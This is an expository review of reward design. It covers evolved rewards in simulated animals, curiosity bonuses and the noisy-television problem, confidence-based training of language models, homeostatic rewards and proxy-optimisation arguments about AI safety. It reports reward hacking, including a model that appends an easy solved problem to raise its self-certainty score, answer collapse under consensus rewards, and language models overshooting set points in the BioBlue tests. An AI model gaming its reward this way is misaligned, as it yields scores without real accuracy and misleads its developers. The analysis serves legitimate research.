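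The simulations are a better test of Baldassarre's division, which would make the worm-hunter's bonus intrinsic because it depends on a record of the agent's own past actions. Yet the bonus behaves like hunger, disappearing when the agent repeats an action and returning as time passes, however well the agent knows the result. Baldassarre expects curiosity about a fact to end once the animal has learned it.

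The reward for opening a box is even harder to classify. It depends on the state of an object in the world. Opening the box relieves no bodily shortage, and the reward doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, since it is the same on the thousandth opening as on the first. Its position on the continuum changes over the agent's life, because opening a full box leads to food on the next step, but in the foodless half of life the benefit may be thousands of steps away.

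Singh and colleagues therefore seem right that selection can produce both kinds of reward in the same way, and that some rewards fit neither description well. But they offer no measure of how directly a reward relates to fitness, and the box shows that this can change within one lifetime. Physiologists can investigate Baldassarre's question of what the signal depends on, as they did with thirst neurons.

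Singh and colleagues also explain why curiosity and similar drives often depend on events in the brain. A reward function has to work in many different environments, and the animal's inner workings are among the few things that stay much the same across them.

### Evolution without a score

Some researchers have built simulations in which selection works as it does in nature, through births and deaths rather than by scoring animals and keeping the best one. In David Ackley and Michael Littman's *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), simulated creatures inherited two neural networks. One evaluated situations, and the other chose actions and learned from those evaluations. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that did only one. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy argued that learning can help an animal adapt only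 if the animal has an inborn way of evaluating its actions, and that this must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population of about 150 agents that gained energy by eating and lost it by living and moving. Agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to have offspring. Each newborn inherited two numbers from its parent, with small random changes. One set the reward for food and the other the reward for movement. Newborns inherited no skills and had to learn to forage from scratch.

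The rewards for food and movement started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was almost always positive in all five runs. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as expected when moving uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns because it gets them moving before they have found food. The same liking could harm adults that already know how to forage. An agent in this world ate only about once every thousand steps but could get the reward for movement at every step, so a strong liking for movement could easily outweigh its interest in food.

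Selection shaped the rewards much less when survival was easy. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and the reward for food stayed only slightly positive. When food periodically moved to another part of the world, the reward for movement became mostly negative in all five runs, although agents lived about as long as before. An evolved reward function therefore depends on the conditions in which agents die as well as on what they need.

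If liking movement is good for the young and bad for adults, the best reward function should change with age. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows up this idea by evolving how the weights of different rewards change over an agent's life, without favouring any order in advance.

Simulations with births and deaths also raise the question of whether animals maximise anything. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that bodily drives work more like limits an animal must stay within. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death below some level may do best by foraging only half the time, chosen at random. Maximising the average of a single reward can't require this randomness, because some fixed choice will always do at least as well.

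### Fear, pits and reluctant predators

In a later simulation, described in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya added predators and let agents inherit rewards for what they saw. They expected prey to evolve something like fear, a negative reward for being near a predator. Most prey did so in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey found predators rewarding, but they also found other prey strongly rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya argue that living in groups protected these prey and made individual fear less necessary.

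The two strategies coexisted within a single run. A lineage that kept to larger groups and one that fled from predators separated after about 5 million steps, and the fleeing lineage became the larger of the two between 8 and 9 million steps. Different sets of proxies can therefore serve fitness in the same environment, at least for a long time.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that fell into a pit lost as much energy as it gained from eating ten items of food. Yet in all five runs in which the population survived, agents evolved a positive reward for being near pits, and many died near them. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the reward evolved because food tended to accumulate near pits, so agents that liked pits would have found more to eat. Moving the food away from the pits would test this. If they are right, selection kept the reward because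 pits were a good proxy for food on average, even though they were deadly in many cases.

When Kanagawa and Doya gave simulated predators large mouths, which made hunting easier, many evolved a negative reward for eating, even though they would starve without prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run, predators that strongly liked eating died out after the prey population collapsed.

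This explanation is less convincing than it looks, because a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its rivals, and selection usually favours the rivals. In the one surviving run where large-mouthed predators found both eating and the sight of prey rewarding, their numbers grew remarkably. Perhaps a predator with a large enough mouth catches prey just by moving around, so selection hardly acts on whether it enjoys eating. The result could also be partly due to chance, since there were so few runs.

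### Programs that write reward functions

Newer systems automate the outer search. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), one program proposes reward functions, another learns from them, and the proposer improves based on how well the learner performs on a separate test. With equal computing power, this method found better reward functions than random search or language models without such training. The test result plays the role of fitness, but people chose this measure, so any mismatch between it and what they want would carry over into the rewards.

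*Habitats* (2026) evolves a population of reward functions without a fixed measure of fitness. Each reward function is a program paired with an agent that trains on it. The system tests every agent on every reward function, and a pair survives only if its agent is the best in the population at earning the pair's reward and also beats random behaviour. The system then modifies the surviving reward functions to create new ones. This favours rewards that an agent can learn to earn and that require a skill the other agents lack, but the survival rule doesn't require that skill to be useful to anyone.

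Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and considers agents that choose their own rewards during their lives. In his proposal, an agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches it. To choose between goals, it estimates how much better than expected things will go:

U = V − V̂,

where V is the reward the agent will really obtain on average and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. A goal that the agent can't reach has no appeal, because both terms are zero. A goal that it has mastered has none either, because its estimate has caught up with the truth. The agent therefore moves on to goals that it can reach but doesn't yet expect to.

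An agent that chooses its own rewards might decide to find everything rewarding. Gershman notes that in nature, an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive long. He argues that his rule also prevents an agent from finding everything rewarding, because the agent would soon expect reward and U would fall to zero.

The agent could still keep U high by learning slowly, so that its expectations never caught up. Gershman replies that slow learning would reduce the reward the agent obtains. That deters the agent only if it also gives some weight to V, which he allows for in a more general version of the rule. He suggests people may differ in this weight, and those who give V less weight may be more prone to deceive themselves.

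## Curiosity rewards in artificial agents

Few programmers let an agent choose its own rewards. More often they write a curiosity reward by hand and add it to the reward for the task:

r = e + βi.

Here e is the task reward at a given step, i is the curiosity bonus and β is the weight of the bonus. The bonus matters most when the task reward is rare. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player may take hundreds of steps between rewards, so an agent that learns only from points gets very little feedback.

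The weight on the curiosity bonus is hard to choose. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used 0.01 in one set of tests on video games. At that weight, a bonus of 1 at every step would add up to a task reward of 1 after 100 steps. Even a small weight therefore offers little protection if the agent finds a bonus that never runs out.

The simplest bonuses, like the one that evolved for the simulated worm-hunter, reward the agent for choosing the places or actions it has tried least. This works on a grid of nine squares, but in a video game nearly every screen differs a little from all earlier ones, so counting visits is almost useless. Researchers have based the bonus on prediction instead.

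### Predicting the effects of actions

An obvious choice for the bonus is the agent's error in predicting the next image. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain the problem with this by describing an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so the leaves go on earning it a bonus, although they have no effect on it. Their design tries to remove such things from the prediction:

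1. A neural network converts each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. A second network, the inverse model, looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the features. Leaves don't help with it, so the features have no reason to include them.
3. A third network, the forward model, uses the current features and the action to predict the next features, φ̂(s′).
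4. The bonus is the size of the forward model's error:

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested the design in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the maze's only reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent with learned features learned to find it every time, even when white noise covered 40 per cent of its view. An agent that predicted raw images also learned the task without noise, but did much worse with it. From 350 steps away, only the agent with learned features succeeded, in two runs out of three.

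The bonus can also run out too soon. In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity crossed about 30 per cent of the first level, then kept falling into a pit that took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because it never saw what lay beyond the pit, it received no bonus that would encourage it to cross. When Pathak and colleagues moved an agent from the first level to the much harder third one, it got stuck, its bonus fell almost to zero and its play slowly deteriorated, which they compare to boredom.

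### The noisy television

Features that reflect the agent's actions exclude leaves, but they don't exclude randomness that the agent itself sets off. Burda and colleagues showed this with a television. Their bonus is surprise,

i = −log p(φ(s′) | s, a),

where a is the action. If the next observation is truly random, even an agent with a perfect model receives an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome (its average surprise), and learning can't reduce it.

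Before this test, curiosity had looked like a good proxy for success. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and other simulated environments without any task reward. With features learned as in Pathak's design, the agents outscored random players in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers build games to lead players towards new things.

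For the television experiment, the researchers used another maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Using learned features did not prevent the slowdown. Because the agent changed the channel itself, an inverse model had to represent the screen to infer which action the agent had taken.

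The same problem arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. To keep agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the previous action at random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that an agent rewarded for prediction error kept crossing between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict which room its next step would leave it in. Like the pigeons that gave up food for useless signals, the agent did worse by seeking uncertain outcomes. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity bonus averaged 2,497.

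### Predicting a random network

The same paper proposed a prediction problem that contains no randomness. The programmers create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. It converts any image x into a list of numbers, which mean nothing but are always the same for the same image. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce these numbers for the images the agent sees. The bonus is its error,

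i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The second network's error is small for images like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus measures novelty rather than surprise. It also takes little compute. The bonus would disappear everywhere if the second network learned to copy the first perfectly, but in a test with handwritten digits, the second network's error on a type of digit stayed high until it had trained on enough examples of that type.

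This method averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In Pitfall!, it averaged −3 points, while people averaged 6,464.

The random network also led agents to seek novelty to excess. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these actions remained novel because they were dangerous and hard to achieve, and so rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also encouraged agents to pursue the nearest novelty. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, but opening an easier door brought an immediate reward, so the agents rarely saved the keys they needed.

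A television can still attract such an agent if its pictures never repeat. The right answer for each picture is fixed, but the second network has not been trained on that picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that white noise earned the highest bonuses in a maze where the agent could watch fresh noise at any time. An agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a single goal. The television had a small effect on performance, reducing the first agent's success rate by about 11 per cent and the single-goal agent's by about 8 per cent.

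Another remedy is to estimate how random each outcome is and reduce the bonus accordingly. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), agents using this method explored almost as well with a television as without one, while agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored much less. But a complicated pattern looks like noise until it has been learned, so an agent that dismisses it too early may never learn it.

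### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward learning progress instead of prediction error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a version in which the agent stores everything it observes and looks for shorter ways to encode it. When it finds one, its bonus is the number of bits saved. An agent in a dark room soon can't compress its observations any further, so it should move on, as it should from random static.

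To see the difference in numbers, suppose an agent predicts the tosses of a coin it knows to be fair, and also predicts whether a light that alternates between red and green will change colour. It first gives a change a probability of one half, and after n changes in a row it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), a standard rule for learning from counts. Progress is the fall in surprise since the previous prediction.

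| Prediction | Surprise from coin (bits) | Progress on coin | Surprise from light (bits) | Progress on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Over 100 predictions, an agent rewarded for surprise would receive 100 bits for watching the coin and 6.7 for watching the light, so it would watch the coin. An agent rewarded for progress would receive nothing for the coin and about 0.99 bits for the light, 0.86 of them within the first ten predictions. After that, it would have little reason to keep watching either.

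The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used the same idea to explain human curiosity. They proposed that the brain estimates how fast it is improving at each activity and is curious about that activity in proportion. Schmidhuber's agent looks for savings across its whole history, while theirs keeps a separate record for each activity, compares recent performance with earlier performance, and turns to the activity that is improving fastest. *The Curious U* notes that this method is an approximation to an ideal learner that needs little computation, and that it is optimal only under specific assumptions. There is also no agreed way to measure progress, so programs described as rewarding it may reward different things.

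Measuring progress takes a lot of computation because the agent has to compare its predictions before and after learning, ideally on the same data. Schmidhuber's version also requires storing a record of the agent's whole life. Pathak's and Burda's teams both considered rewarding progress but rejected it as impractical at the scale they needed.

Luck can also look like progress, as it could for the people guessing what the cartoon monsters liked. Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses in blocks of ten and is rewarded for any increase in correct guesses from one block to the next, with no penalty for decreases. It would earn an average reward of about 0.9 per block indefinitely through luck alone, so the coin could trap it as a noisy television does. Counting decreases as negative rewards brings the average back to zero, but the agent then needs many blocks to distinguish real progress from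 luck. If progress requires a breakthrough, as at Mario's pit, this reward helps no more than prediction error does.

Even a perfect measure of progress would be a proxy. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

### Toys that never wear out

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, September 2026) sets out a research agenda that compares how intrinsic rewards fail. Rewards for novelty and prediction error can lead to "noise-staring", in which an agent keeps watching random noise because it stays unpredictable. Rewards for control have the opposite problem, since they can keep an agent near things it can predict. One such reward is *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes next. Empowerment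 is high where the agent has many options with predictable results, so the agent may keep flipping a switch with many settings, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy".

A reward for information gain can fail in the same way. Belikov's example is a fair die. The agent doesn't know which face will come up until it throws the die, so every throw brings ln 6, or about 1.8, nats of information (2.6 bits). Similarly, someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing more about the coin from another toss, but does learn how it landed. The programmer has to specify what the information is about, because a reward for learning about the die itself would run out, while a reward for learning the state of the world would not.

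Two agents can both earn the maximum reward for empowerment without doing anything useful if one sends random messages and the other answers each message predictably. Normalising a novelty bonus can hide a similar failure. If a program scales novelty to the current batch of experience, some episodes will always rank as the most novel, even as the agent's overall behaviour becomes less varied.

Belikov thinks no change to the agent is likely to solve this problem, and proposes changing its world instead. Every action would use energy, and only food would restore it. An agent that ran low would move weakly and erratically, which would reduce its control and therefore its reward. So it would have to leave the toy to eat, even though eating itself would earn no reward. The agenda reports no results from this experiment. Scarce energy would limit how long an agent could play without a break. But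 an agent that found enough food could eat and go straight back to the toy, much as the starlings ate freely every afternoon and returned to their useless signals the next day.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews theories that reverse the usual relation between drives like thirst and drives like curiosity. In these theories, an animal's single underlying objective is something like keeping a wide variety of actions and experiences open to it, and it drinks because dying of thirst would end that variety. In one such theory, the reward includes the unpredictability of outcomes, so an agent would still be rewarded for watching coin flips. The danger of running out of energy would limit how long it could watch, as in Belikov's proposal.

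### Simulated flies

Most tests of curiosity rewards measure how well an agent explores or plays. In October 2026, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues asked instead, in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, which rewards make an agent behave like an animal. Earlier researchers had recorded brain activity in nine fruit flies as they walked on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted with 66.5 per cent accuracy whether the fly would go left or right, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

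Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards, including Pathak's and both teams' successors to it, and no task reward. They then turned off learning, put each simulated fly on a virtual ball and tried to predict its turns from its network's activity. Nine of the 20 methods produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. Among the curiosity rewards, only a method called Never Give Up came close to the real flies, at 65.4 per cent.

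The best overall match was DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), a reward for skill discovery. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a randomly chosen label. It earns reward when a second network can identify the label from the agent's sensations, and also for varying its actions. It therefore learns a different way of moving for each label. With DIAYN, network activity predicted turns with 82.1 per cent accuracy, which is further from the flies' figure than the result for Never Give Up. But DIAYN matched the flies on another measure, the accuracy of predicting turns from brain or network activity divided by the accuracy of predicting them from earlier movements. This ratio was about 1.10 for real flies, 1.10 for DIAYN and 0.99 for Never Give Up.

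DIAYN also reproduced the differences between individual flies, some of which turned mostly left and others mostly right. Its runs differed partly because each of the nine test runs used a different label. But an untrained version with the same labels varied much less, so the reward also contributed. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a population of flies might explore more ground if each fly kept to its own strategy.

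The experiment is weak evidence about what flies find rewarding. Every method used the same settings and could choose only among seven movements, and some methods might have done better under other conditions. A fly's turning habits could also be inborn rather than learned from any reward. The result does show that a reward that produces good exploration in a game can produce very unnatural behaviour in a simulated animal.

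### Is sampling curiosity?

Researchers now use the word "curiosity" for language models too. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, November 2026) argues that most of these uses are mistaken. A language model in use is a fixed function from the text it has received to probabilities for the next piece of text. Programmers can make its answers more varied by sampling less probable text or generating many attempts. That may help it find a solution, but the variety doesn't depend on what it has yet to learn.

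Amayuelas and colleagues set four conditions for calling an agent curious. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns after the original observations have left its context, the text it can currently read. For example, an agent studying a new material would meet these conditions if it compared rival hypotheses, ran the experiment most likely to distinguish between them, and used the result to plan later experiments. An agent that generated many hypotheses and tested them in arbitrary order would not meet all four. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose what to investigate.

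One objection is that language models do learn from the text in front of them, and predict better as observations accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but say that it does not by itself make an agent choose informative actions or remember the results. Their conclusion seems too broad for agents that reason in writing before they act and keep notes. Such an agent might choose an experiment because it would separate two hypotheses, and record the result in a file. They themselves say that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a model, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model lacks it. They propose tests that could settle whether it does, such as checking whether better predictions last after experimenters clear the context but keep the agent's notes.

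Rewarding learning progress remains difficult in artificial agents. WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises them after each observation, got its best results from rewarding prediction error. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

The paper's first condition concerns a more basic problem. Some training methods calculate a "curiosity" bonus from how low a probability a model assigns to its own answer. This bonus measures the model's output rather than the world's response, so the model can earn it without finding anything out.

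### Models rewarded for their own confidence

Other methods instead reward a language model for being sure of its answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. The reward was "self-certainty", which is high when the model's probabilities for each next piece of text are concentrated on a few options instead of spread evenly. A small model trained this way improved almost as much on mathematics as one rewarded for correct answers. It also improved by 65 per cent on a programming test, on which the other model did not improve.

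These gains are possible because a model's confidence is a fairly good proxy for being right. But confidence can also rise when accuracy doesn't. When Zhao and colleagues measured certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to end its answer with an easy problem it had already solved. The copy assigned high certainty to that part, which raised the average for the whole answer. Measuring certainty with the current model, which changes during training, prevented this particular trick.

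Agreement among a model's own answers is a similar proxy. The program asks the model the same question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found that this at first worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. With longer training, performance collapsed, as the model learned to give the same answer to every question. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which studied several rewards based on a model's own certainty, also found early gains followed by a decline, in some cases to below the model's performance before training.

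A calculation shows how one reward can produce both the gains and the collapse. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is 48 per cent. If training for agreement makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent and its average reward rises from 0.6 to 1. The model has learned no new mathematics, and it now always gets the 30 harder questions wrong.

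A model that answers "1" to every question gets nearly all of them wrong, yet it earns an average reward of 1, the same as the model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Training could produce either one, depending on where the model starts and how it changes, and the reward would not correct a move from the better model to the worse.

An agent that predicts its environment can have its mistakes corrected by what happens next. If it becomes certain that a fair coin will land heads, about half the tosses will prove it wrong. The television can keep rewarding that agent for no good reason, but the images still come from outside and can contradict its predictions. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself lacks this outside check, so it can earn the same reward for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer. It is like a mouse that could taste a drink but had no signal from its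 gut or blood to show whether the drink had hydrated it.

Developers can stop training before the collapse, or combine the confidence reward with rewards from outside graders. But to see when accuracy has started to fall, they need some questions whose answers they already know.

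## Homeostatic rewards in artificial agents

Some researchers give artificial agents a reward modelled on thirst or hunger, rather than one for curiosity or confidence. The reward depends on a variable such as a robot's battery charge, and it stops when the variable reaches its set point. One proposal is that satisfiable goals like these would make powerful AI systems safer.

### Reward as a fall in drive

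Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, turned Hull's theory of need reduction into a formula. An agent's internal state H is a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its water and its food, and each has a set point h*. The drive d is the distance of the internal state from the set points:

d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the constants n and m control the shape. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

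r = d(Hₜ) − d(Hₜ₊₁).

Suppose water is the only variable, its set point is 100, and the drive is the squared distance from that point (n = 2 and m = 1). An agent starts at 90 and takes three drinks of 5 units each.

| Drink | Water level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 95 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 95 to 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 to 105 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

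The same drink brings less reward as thirst fades, and drinking past the set point brings a penalty, so the formula discourages excess drinking without a separate rule.

With suitable constants, the model reproduces other features of animal motivation. One is a dislike of risk. At a level of 80, an agent gets a reward of 300 for a guaranteed 10 units, but an average of 200 for an even chance of 20 units or nothing. Another is competition between needs, which appears if the drive is the straight-line distance (n = m = 2). An agent that is 10 units short of water and drinks 5 then gets a reward of 5 if it lacks nothing else, but only about 3 if it is also 10 units short of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hungry animals worked less for water and thirsty animals worked less for food.

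Real thirst differs from the formula in that water in a mouse's mouth releases dopamine before the mouse's blood has changed. Keramati's later cocaine model also adds a moving set point. Still, the formula has a mathematical property that appeals to programmers.

### Why it does not pay to become thirsty

Agents usually count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If dₜ is the drive at step t, the agent's total reward is

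Σ γᵗ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁) = d₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗdₜ₊₁,

where both sums run from t = 0 onwards. To see why, consider the drive after the first step, d₁. It enters the total as −d₁ when the agent arrives in that state and as +γd₁ when the agent leaves it, which together make −(1 − γ)d₁. The same happens at every later step, with one more factor of γ each time. The agent cannot change its starting drive, d₀, so it can raise the total only by reducing the sum on the right, which is its discounted deviation from the set point. An agent that maximises this reward therefore also stays as close to its set point as it can.

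*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that this result requires discounting. If γ = 1, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent that stayed thirsty for years and drank at the last moment would earn as much as one that drank at once and stayed hydrated.

The formula also gives an agent no benefit from creating a need in order to satisfy it. An agent that lets its water fall from 100 to 95 receives a reward of −25, then +25 when it drinks the 5 units back, for a total of zero. With γ = 0.9, the total is −2.5, because the gain comes a step later than the loss and is discounted.

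If the agent were rewarded for restoring its water but not penalized for losing it, it would learn to dehydrate itself. Each round trip would earn 25, and a thousand of them would earn 25,000, while an agent that stayed at 100 would earn nothing. Larger losses would earn even more, since a fall to 80 followed by a 20-unit drink earns 400.

### What homeostatic agents have learned

Because the agent counts future deviations, it can learn to act before a need arises. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell warned an agent that cold was coming. At first the agent's temperature dropped on every trial, but with training it learned to shiver at the bell and not when there was no threat. If the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees, an agent that waits has a squared deviation of 4. An agent that first warms itself by 1 degree has a squared deviation of 1 before the cold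 and 1 after it, for a total of 2. Keramati and Gutkin proved that offsetting half of the drop in advance is best when discounting is slight. Real animals also shiver at cues that predict cold, and their temperature rises above normal.

The agent may also move away from a set point for a while if this helps it later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to fever, in which body temperature rises above its usual level while the body fights an infection.

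In other simulations, agents with bodies learned to move around because they had to reach food, even though movement itself was not rewarded. Agents have learned from camera-like images as well as simple lists of numbers, and the method has worked on a real robot. One group split the agent into several learners, each responsible for one need, which competed to choose the next action. This made learning more efficient in complex environments. Another group explored whether agents that track each other's drives might come to help each other.

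These agents still have to explore. An agent that has found water must decide how long to stay near it and when to look for food, but a fall in drive rewards it only after it has found food. Yoshida and colleagues therefore suggest adding a curiosity reward. Learning is also harder because the best action depends on the state of the agent's body as well as on its surroundings. With 100 locations and ten levels each of food and water, the agent has 10,000 situations to learn about instead of 100.

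It is less clear which goals have a natural set point. Keramati and Gutkin cautioned against extending their formula to money, company or novelty, which have no obvious regulatory system. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a proposal that people set themselves financial targets that work like set points, and evidence that the mouse brain regulates social contact in a similar way to food and water.

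### Bounded goals as a safety measure

Writers on the dangers of AI often imagine a system that always pursues more of something, the standard example being the "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) summarises Roland Pihlakas's argument for giving AI systems several homeostatic goals instead. Each goal is met within a certain range, and going beyond that range harms the goal itself. Pihlakas argues that this lowers the stakes of each goal and gives the system less reason to do anything extreme.

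*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically what can go wrong without such limits. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited. The paper proves that if the robot settles on the best state according to its proxy, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

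Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site has a score for each, and its overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. Suppose that the site starts with 4 on each, that no score can go below 0, and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The total can rise at first from 16 to about 19.7, as the site uses its spare resources to raise those two scores. But the site then takes resources from diversity and well-being until both are at 0 and the other two scores are about 7.1, which lowers the total to 14.1.

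Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad under two conditions. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that sufficiently extreme states of the world are either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough to cause this outcome.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold without the proxy doing any harm. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are equally valuable, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if we start with 3 units of each but a gain if we start with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it rules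 out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, and proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department might do better research for a while by counting publications. But if it continued until its papers had as little significance as possible, no number of papers would make up for the loss. This condition is more plausible, but it too concerns only the long run, not how soon the harm begins.

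Both arguments assume that the robot always gains by getting more of what its proxy measures, but a robot whose goal has a set point stops gaining once it reaches that point. If the website's set points are 4 for revenue and 4 for engagement, it can meet both and then has no reason to take more from diversity or well-being. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on limiting an AI's power to optimise as a remedy for badly specified objectives. A set point instead limits the AI's reason to use that power.

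However, a set point doesn't protect the goals it omits. With revenue and engagement at 4, diversity and well-being could each be from 0 to about 5.8, so the total could be from 8 to 19.7. The lower figure is worse than the 14.1 that results from maximising, and the site's objective neither encourages nor discourages this outcome.

### Language models that overshoot

Even a clearly stated set point may not produce bounded behaviour. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks using only text and numbers. In the simplest, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and then the quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model could see the rules and the full history of its actions and rewards. It earned a point for every unit it added, but if the quantity was more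 than 10 units from the target, it lost points equal to ten times the distance. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

Both models mostly succeeded at this. But when they had to hold two independent quantities at a target of 100, both models sometimes drove one quantity far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second after it had passed its target, leaving it 227 units too high. In the worst run shown, the model added larger and larger amounts to the second quantity, which finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first stayed within about 10 units of its target for most of the run.

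The model was not exploiting a loophole in the reward. Near the end of the worst run, it gained 325 points in one step for adding 325 units but lost more than 100,000 for being so far above the target. It should have added nothing and waited. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's reward, this one gives points for consumption itself, so the best strategy is to stay near the top of the permitted range. That could explain an excess of 10 units, but not one of thousands.

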